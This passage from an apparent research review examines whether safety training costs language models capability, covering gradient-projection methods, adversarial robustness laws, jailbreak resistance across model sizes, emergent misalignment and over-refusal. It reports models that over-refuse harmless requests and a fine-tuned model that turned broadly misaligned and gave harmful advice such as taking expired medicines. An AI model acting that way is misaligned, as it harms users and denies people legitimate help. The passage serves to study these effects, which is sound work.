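Suppose a row of W receives vectors with two entries, and all general questions produce (1, 0). A harmful request produces (0.6, 0.8), and training on that request would change the row by (0.3, 0.4). The projection removes the first entry of this change and leaves (0, 0.4). The output for general questions then doesn't change, and the output for the harmful request changes by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Without the projection, the general output would have changed by 0.3 and the output for the harmful request by 0.5. Because the projection reduces the second change from 0.5 to 0.32, the model takes longer to learn to refuse.

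Niu and colleagues compared their method with several others on the same models. The comparison with W-DOOR is especially useful because the two methods made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost equally safe on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. GSM8K tests school mathematics, MATH tests competition mathematics, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over a fixed set of alternatives.

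| Training | Harmful answers on HarmBench (%) | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.83 | 81.65 | 74.80 | 94.35 |
| W-DOOR | 0.51 | 57.85 | 37.15 | 75.96 |
| Null-space | 0.50 | 81.96 | 75.05 | 94.33 |

W-DOOR halved the model's score on MATH, while null-space training left it unchanged. The largest loss with null-space training on any of the seven tests of general skill was 0.04 points. On six of the safety tests, null-space training did better on four and W-DOOR on two. These results are probably the best evidence that a model of this size can learn to refuse and keep its general skills.

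Llama-3-8B-Instruct did less well, losing 2.92 points on AlpacaEval and about 0.7 on each of two difficult tests of science and mathematics, though its scores on GSM8K and programming rose slightly. The guarantee covers only the 1,000 sampled questions, and it is approximate because the method ignores components below the threshold. Anything those questions don't represent can still change.

Protecting more of a model's general skill makes safety training less effective. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 questions, general skill improved but safety fell, because fewer free directions remained. Young's geometry of the alignment tax also implies that protecting enough capabilities leaves no free direction for safety. The trade-off was harsher with the KL penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models safe but much less skilled, and adding the penalty preserved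 their skills but left them much less safe.

### A claim to have eliminated the tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *SAVeR²* that they effectively eliminated the tax in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. (This is a different Sun from the one who led *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*.) Their method rewards a model for recognising harmful intent in its reasoning, keeping both its reasoning and its answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering useful advice when it refuses. The same training also includes mathematics, code and general questions.

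At each step, the method compares the safety gradient s with the reasoning gradient g. If their dot product is negative, an update along s would harm reasoning, and the method replaces s with

s − (s · g / ‖g‖²) g

For g = (1, 0) and s = (−0.6, 0.8), the method removes the part of s that opposes g, leaving (0, 0.8). If s is (0.6, 0.8), the two gradients don't conflict, so the method leaves s unchanged. Null-space training would remove the component of s along g in both cases, whereas this method can keep changes that improve both safety and reasoning.

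The average score on five general tests rose from 45.9 to 47.4 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 in the 7-billion one, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 in the 14-billion one. The smallest model's average improved, whereas displacement would predict that it lost the most. But some individual scores fell. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the 14-billion one lost 3.1 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1, lost 1.3 points on MMLU. "Eliminated" is therefore too strong. The proof guarantees only that the direct, first-order effect of the safety gradient on reasoning isn't harmful, and it leaves a further term that grows with the square of the learning rate.

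It is also hard to say which part of the method preserved the skills. Without the projection, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 lower on LiveCodeBench. Without the reasoning data, it scored 2.5 and 3.6 points lower. Training on reasoning could hide a loss of skill, because a model might gain five points from the extra practice and lose five from the safety training. The right baseline would be the same model after the reasoning training alone. Sun, Liu and colleagues use that baseline when they define the tax of a single step, but their main results compare the finished models with the originals.

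### What refusal tests measure

Most of these remedies preserve skill while a model learns to refuse openly harmful questions, which is a shallow constraint. Huang and colleagues, for example, count a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word as harmful. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, because they think these usually require defences beyond fine-tuning. A model can pass such tests without being safe more widely. Xie and colleagues' R1-ACT model gave safe responses 98.4 per cent of the time on three tests, but 40 per cent of its answers on a fourth, BeaverTails, were harmful.

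The reasoning behind a refusal can also be poor. Sun, Liu and colleagues used a benchmark that scores a model's safety analysis separately from its answer. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave safe answers 99.9 per cent of the time, but its reasoning passed only 40.9 per cent of the time. Their own method raised this to 76.3 per cent with no loss in average general skill, so a somewhat deeper constraint doesn't have to make a model less capable.

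The same method reached 77.9 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model but only 30.6 per cent in the smallest one. A small model may therefore fail to learn the constraint rather than lose its other skills. The smallest model also trained on half as many prompts as the 7-billion one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Can the tax be negative?

Some researchers argue that safety training makes a capable model more capable. Askell and colleagues concluded in 2021 that modest interventions do not compromise large models. Bai and colleagues later asked whether alignment training reduces capabilities, and for large models their answer was "an almost-categorical no". When they applied their training to models already fine-tuned on code, the models became better at programming, presumably because they followed instructions better. On this view, a developer has little reason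 to release a model without alignment training.

This argument is good evidence about the whole training package, but weaker evidence about the safety rule. It compares a finished assistant with a raw model that has never learned to answer questions, so the gains from learning to be helpful can outweigh any loss from learning to refuse. A test of the rule itself would compare two assistants with equal training in helpfulness, only one of which had also learned to refuse. Bai and colleagues trained both kinds and found the purely helpful assistants much easier to provoke into harmful responses, but their main comparison of general skill uses raw models as the baseline.

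Benchmark scores also don't measure the extra computing that safety measures need. Safety training needs little compared with pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second) for the reinforcement learning of their largest model, against 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, or 1.6 per cent. But a safety check in the model's reasoning adds computing to every answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues train their models to assess even harmless requests before answering them. If the assessment took 100 tokens and the rest of the answer 1,000, the model would generate 10 per cent more text each time.

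Refusals can also make a model less useful. A chemist with a legitimate reason to ask about a dangerous compound gets no answer from a model that refuses all such questions. Mathematics and programming tests don't include these questions, so a model can show a negative tax on them and still be less useful to the chemist. If the rule really requires the refusal, this loss comes from a built-in conflict between the rule and usefulness.

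## Constraints that do need more capacity

Learning to refuse took little capacity in most of these experiments, partly because the harmful requests were plainly worded and the model was allowed to miss a few. A developer may want a more demanding rule, such as one that holds however a request is disguised, or one that covers every harmful request and no harmless ones. A product may also need hundreds of rules at once.

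### Rules that must hold for every input

People who try to trick a model keep changing their wording until one version gets through, so the rule has to work on every version they could find. The same problem is easier to define for image networks. Changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

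Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to resist such changes. Ordinary training reduces the loss L(θ, x, y) for parameters θ, a picture x and its label y. Adversarial training reduces the average over all pictures of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over every change δ that the attacker may make

For each picture, the method repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, pulling back any that go beyond the permitted range. It then trains the network on the altered picture.

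"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes an experiment on handwritten digits that started with a very small network and repeatedly doubled its size. Ordinary training made even small networks accurate. After adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause mistakes, the small networks gave every picture the same label, but larger ones learned to classify both original and altered pictures. Altering a picture can't change the answer of a network that always gives the same one, but such a network is useless, much like a language model that refuses every request.

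This looks like displacement, because a small network could learn the skill alone but not together with the constraint. It isn't proof, because training can fail even when suitable parameters exist. Larger networks lost some skill too. On unaltered CIFAR10 pictures, a wide network scored 95.2 per cent after ordinary training and 87.3 per cent after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 45.8 per cent under the strongest attack.

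Size alone may not provide much protection. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that wider networks resisted simple gradient-based attacks better but remained vulnerable to the stronger CW attack. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained network using the loss function from that attack, and its accuracy was 46.8 per cent, about the same as with their own loss function. The benefit of extra capacity therefore seems to depend on training the network for robustness.

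### The price of a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that robustness can require many more parameters than fitting the data does. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. If the constant is small, a small change to the input can't change the output much.

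Suppose a network with p parameters fits n examples of d numbers each, with labels that are partly random, and fits them more closely than the predictable part of the labels allows. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant L must be at least

√(nd/p)

The proof is another counting argument. When the input dimension d is large, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value on almost all typical inputs, so it can rarely produce opposite labels. The chance that one fixed function fits n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). The number of functions that a network with p parameters of limited precision can compute grows exponentially with p, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels.

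The standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 pictures of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million:

| Parameters | Smallest Lipschitz constant, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (n) | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 47 million (nd) | 1 |

A network with about nd parameters can fit the examples smoothly by storing each one's position and label. It outputs each label near its position and zero elsewhere. This takes d + 1 numbers per example, so the law is close to the best possible.

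Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the digit experiments by Mądry and colleagues, but called the comparison highly speculative. Pictures of digits vary in far fewer independent ways than their 784 pixels would allow. With 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the law suggests roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at about 3 million.

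*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data without the concentration property that the original proof uses, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers cases such as sequences in which each example depends on the previous one. The proven bound includes a factor of 1/512, which makes it much weaker than the simple formula. In the first row of the table, this factor lowers the minimum from 28 to about 0.05, which rules out almost nothing. The law is therefore a better guide to how the required size grows than to how large a particular network must be.

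The formula can be applied loosely to safety training. If each of Sun and colleagues' 10,000 safety examples were a point in 4,096 dimensions, nd would be about 41 million, or 0.5 per cent of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. That is a small part of the model, though far more than a refusal rule needs on ordinary inputs. The estimate covers only variations on the training examples, and an attacker can start from a request the developer never thought of.

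### Robustness on new inputs

A network can need far more parameters to resist attacks on new inputs than on its training examples. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to classify N training examples robustly if the two classes are far enough apart, where d is the number of input dimensions. For new examples, the required number can grow exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

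The proof uses a grid with, say, ten positions along each of d − 1 axes. Each grid point has an arbitrary label, plus or minus. Along the last axis, the plus points lie slightly above ½ and the minus points slightly below. Without an attacker, the network only has to check whether a point is above or below ½. But an attacker who can move points slightly further than their distance from ½ can put any of them exactly at ½, where its position on that axis no longer indicates its label. The network must then identify the point from its position in the grid and recall its label.

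With three axes the network has to memorise 100 labels, and with 21 it has to memorise 10²⁰. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing that many labels would take about 3.5 billion models with 8 billion parameters each. The capacity needed still grows exponentially with the number of axes if the network is allowed to get a small fixed share of the labels wrong.

If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the required capacity grows exponentially with k instead of d. Li and colleagues cite evidence that handwritten digits vary in about ten dimensions, which would greatly reduce the capacity needed. They conjecture that robustness on new pictures remains poor because of the limits of practical networks rather than of training methods.

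That conjecture goes further than the theorem, which shows only that some sets of labels are this hard. The labels in the grid have no pattern, so the network has to memorise them. Harmful requests do have a pattern, since a request for a bomb recipe is still about bombs after someone rewords it. A model that recognises the meaning could handle many disguises with one rule. The theorem is more relevant to disguises whose meaning the model can't recognise, because it would have to learn those one by one.

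### Attacks on language models of different sizes

Published results are mixed on whether larger language models are more robust. In the studies Canale reviews, models trained with human feedback became harder to trick as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. But one attack, which fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, needed fewer examples to work on larger models. Another study found no relation between size and resistance within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

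Canale made a more controlled comparison using Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text. Another team had already turned eight of these models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then trained them against an attack that searches for tokens that change the classification. Canale registered a plan before looking at the outcomes, then reanalysed the team's public data to find how much computing each model needed to limit the attack to a success rate of at most 10 per cent while keeping accuracy on unaltered messages within 2 points of its starting value.

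All sixteen runs, two at each size, reached the target. The compute they needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95 per cent interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78). A model with ten times as many parameters needed about four times as much compute for the defence and ten times as much for pre-training. The defence's compute therefore fell from about 0.3 per cent of pre-training compute for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

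The smallest model, with only 7.6 million parameters, learned to resist the attack and lost no more than 2 points of accuracy. So a worst-case rule does not necessarily need a large network if the task is simple and the attack is familiar.

The exponent is less certain. To keep the amount of computing similar across sizes, the other team had trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which probably made the small models seem to need more computing than they do. The four smallest sizes were trained for the same number of rounds, and for them alone the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87. The evaluation also used the same type of attack as the training. No model trained against a weaker attack reached the target, so a large network doesn't make up for training against the wrong attack. Canale also reports the other team's finding that attackers gained more from extra computing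 than defenders did.

### When the broader rule is easier to learn

A constraint can also be demanding because the model has to learn where it stops applying. Training examples cover only some inputs, and they may fit a much broader rule as well as they fit the intended one.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and in one case advised a bored user to take expired medicines. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, expressing harmful aims or advice, compared with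 none before fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so the insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the answers. Code that secretly endangers the user fits both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm the user".

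A linear model shows why training might produce the broader rule. Suppose each input has two entries. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 only for programming questions. The output measures how harmful the answer is, and the weights start at (0, 0). Training requires an output of 1 on programming questions, whose input is (1, 1). The smallest change that achieves this gives the weights (0.5, 0.5). Other questions, with input (1, 0), then get an output of 0.5, although no training example required it. The weights (0, 1) would fit the same examples and keep the output at 0 for other questions, but they are 1.4 times as far from the starting point. Both solutions fit in the same two-weight model, so lack of capacity doesn't cause the spillover.

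*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes similar findings by Soligo and others in real language models. Becoming misaligned in general took a smaller change to the parameters than becoming misaligned in one narrow area, and the general solution was more stable. A KL penalty could keep the misalignment narrow, but it spread after a little further training without the penalty.

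Evidence on model size also counts against displacement. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in about 50 per cent of cases with GPT-4.1, a more recent model than GPT-4o, and almost none in weaker models. If models learned the broad rule because they had no room for the narrow one, we would expect more misalignment in the weaker models. However, Kaczér and colleagues cite work that used other training data and produced the effect in small models, with half a billion parameters. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a single rank-1 LoRA addition can be enough to produce it.

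The effect may be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models immediately, but that answer length largely explained this recovery. When the lengths were made equal, the models repeatedly cycled between misalignment and recovery. How a narrow rule spreads can therefore depend on features of the examples that are unrelated to the rule.

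### Keeping a rule narrow

Training settings alone may not keep the rule narrow. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that learned the examples equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. A different schedule wouldn't help in the linear model either, because every step on (1, 1) changes both weights equally. To keep the rule narrow, training has to include some information about the other questions.

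Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to supply it. One was a KL penalty that kept the model's outputs close to the original's. It prevented broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour and made it worse at learning an unusual arithmetic task. This is probably because they calculated the penalty on the new training examples, so it opposed the change those examples were meant to produce. Marek and colleagues instead applied their penalty against forgetting to general text, which left the model freer to change on the new task.

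Mixing in ordinary helpful answers worked better when they chose the answers carefully. They scored each one by

(loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / loss of the aligned model

with a small constant added to the denominator. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, for instance, the score is about 0.5. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the aligned one does, so training on it pushes hardest against the unwanted broad rule. This gave the best overall results, preventing broad misalignment while the model still learned both the narrow behaviour and harmless new tasks. In the linear model, one example with input (1, 0) and target 0 does the same job.

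A narrow rule therefore needs extra information about where it stops applying, but often not much. If the model already distinguishes programming from other topics, "only in code" adds one condition to the rule. It is difficult to find examples that teach this condition, since the narrow dataset doesn't include it.

### Over-refusal

Refusal can spread in the same way, and a common result is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. A dataset of harmful requests followed by refusals can fit both "refuse to help with serious harm" and "refuse anything that mentions a weapon". The broader rule is simpler to apply. The models that refused benign questions about 16 countries may have learned a similar rule.

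Even a low rate of over-refusal matters, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses all of those and 1 per cent of the rest. In a million requests, it makes 1,000 correct refusals and 9,990 mistaken ones, so about ten in eleven of its refusals are mistaken. The model would still get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests.

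For this reason, Canale proposes that every safety target should limit over-refusal as well as lost capability. Otherwise, a developer could meet the target with a model that refuses everything. The measurement would also underestimate what safety training requires, since a crude rule needs less information than a precise one.

Adding refusals to the training data can also affect unrelated answers. The scoring method that Kaczér and colleagues used ranked many refusals highly, because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. When they included those refusals, the model gave more incoherent answers to general questions, so they filtered the refusals out.

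Robustness makes it harder to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If an attacker can disguise a harmful request as any of the harmless ones close to it, a fully robust model has to refuse those harmless requests too. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorems by assuming that the two classes are further apart than the attacker can reach. Without such a gap, no classifier of any size is robust.

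The wording of a request often doesn't separate acceptable uses from harmful ones. A chemistry teacher and someone posing as one can send the same words, and a model with no other information must treat both alike, however many parameters it has. This part of over-refusal comes from a built-in conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering legitimate ones. Many other cases need only knowledge. For example, answering a question about mixing two cleaning products may require knowledge of whether they produce a poisonous gas. A model without that knowledge can only guess or refuse, while a larger one that has it can draw the line more accurately.

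### Adding a language

Some additions take up capacity because they contain a lot to learn. A new language is the clearest example, as in the *ATlAS* study and the tiny model that could not learn Spanish without losing English.

By a rough estimate, a language contains far more information than a rule. If a language has 50,000 words, matching each word to one of 50,000 meanings takes log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, so the vocabulary alone takes about 780,000 bits. A rule that a 50-word instruction can state takes at most 2,400 bits, so the vocabulary takes over 300 times as many bits. The estimate would be lower if it counted the words that related languages share, and higher if it included spelling, grammar and idiom.

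Yet by this estimate the vocabularies of 100 languages would take only 78 million bits, or about 0.3 per cent of what an 8-billion-parameter model can store, so vocabulary alone shouldn't leave such a model short of capacity. The rest of the competition for capacity probably comes from other things that help predict text in each language, such as names, set phrases and local facts. There is always more of this to store, so a model with spare capacity could keep improving in every language.

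A narrow rule is different because a model can finish learning it. Once the model has learned which requests to refuse and how to decline them, devoting more capacity to the rule brings no further improvement.

### Many rules at once

A thousand small rules might together need as much capacity as one language, but storage alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. Even a thousand arbitrary lists of 21,400 bits each would take less than 0.1 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. Rules may also conflict, but recording which rule takes priority in each pair would add only 4,950 bits for a hundred rules, or one bit per pair. Interference between the rules could be a more serious problem. So could the share of dimensions they occupy, which would grow with the number of rules if each needs its own direction.

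Canale proposes a way to measure how the effort grows. For each risk r, such as false answers or flattery, the burden B_r(N) is the amount of some resource that a given training method needs to bring a model of size N to a fixed safety target. The resource can be the number of failures to correct, the training data or computing, or the capability lost. The hypothesis is that

B_r(N) = a_r N^α

where a_r is a constant and the exponent α can differ between risks. If the available budget grows in proportion to N, the burden takes a share of it proportional to N^(α − 1). That share falls as models grow if α is below 1, stays the same if α is 1, and rises if α is above 1.

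When several burdens add up, the one with the largest exponent eventually dominates. Suppose two risks each take 1 per cent of the budget at 1 billion parameters, with exponents of 0.5 and 1.2:

| Parameters | First risk | Second risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 100 billion | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

A developer who tested only the first two sizes would see the total share fall and might expect it to keep falling. Canale proves that if the true total is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a single power law fitted to small models always underestimates the total for larger ones.

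The Pythia experiment gave one such exponent, 0.60. For the others, Canale trained seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, again registering the plan in advance. In each run, Canale trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the released model, using the same settings at every size, until the model met the target with its MMLU score within 2 points of its starting value. All the questions offered two answers. To pass the truthfulness test, a model could choose the false answer at most 10 per cent of the time. The test of stated dispositions included questions about whether the model would, for example, seek power or resist correction, and at most 5 per cent of its answers could be risky.

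| Constraint | Exponent for computing | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |

Both exponents are well below 1, and each training example takes computing in proportion to the model's size, so the larger models must have needed fewer examples. By the fitted curves, a model ten times as large needed about an eleventh as many examples for truthfulness and less than a third as many for dispositions. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's views, the exponent was 0.89, but that estimate is too uncertain to tell whether the computing required grows more slowly than the model.

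The truthfulness result depends heavily on the models' starting error rates. The smallest model chose false answers 53 per cent of the time and the largest 12 per cent, so the largest was almost at the target before any training. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval that extended to 1. The exponent for dispositions hardly changed under a similar test. But for both constraints, the burden grew faster among the larger models, and at 72 billion parameters it could still be growing in proportion to model size.

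The smallest models came closest to displacement. The half-billion-parameter model met the targets for truthfulness and dispositions in only one of six runs, because it lost too much general knowledge while learning. When Canale repeated the experiment with a second family, Qwen3, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) never met either target. But Canale used the same learning rate for every size, and a rate that suits a large model may damage a small one. Repeating the small runs with gentler settings would help show whether the small models lacked capacity or suffered from interference.

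Each run behind these exponents taught one constraint to a fresh copy of the model, so no model had to keep an earlier correction while learning the next. The exponents therefore do not show what happens when one model has to learn all the rules. Canale notes that the experiments did not test whether corrections use up capability or whether any losses they cause add up.

One result suggests that the capacity needed for several constraints isn't simply the sum of what each needs alone. Training on truthfulness also reduced risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions reduced false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely changed either. Some constraints may therefore use mostly the same capacity, as a general tendency to be honest would cover many separate rules about lying. This spillover makes a single rule hard to keep narrow, but it could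 reduce the capacity that a set of related rules needs.

A direct test would be to teach the same model 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated rules, measure its general skill each time, and repeat this at several model sizes. Each model should be trained on the rules one after another and, in a separate run, on all of them together with general text. If skill fell only when the rules were taught one after another, interference would be the cause. If skill also fell with joint training, and did so with fewer rules in smaller models, the cause would probably be limited capacity.
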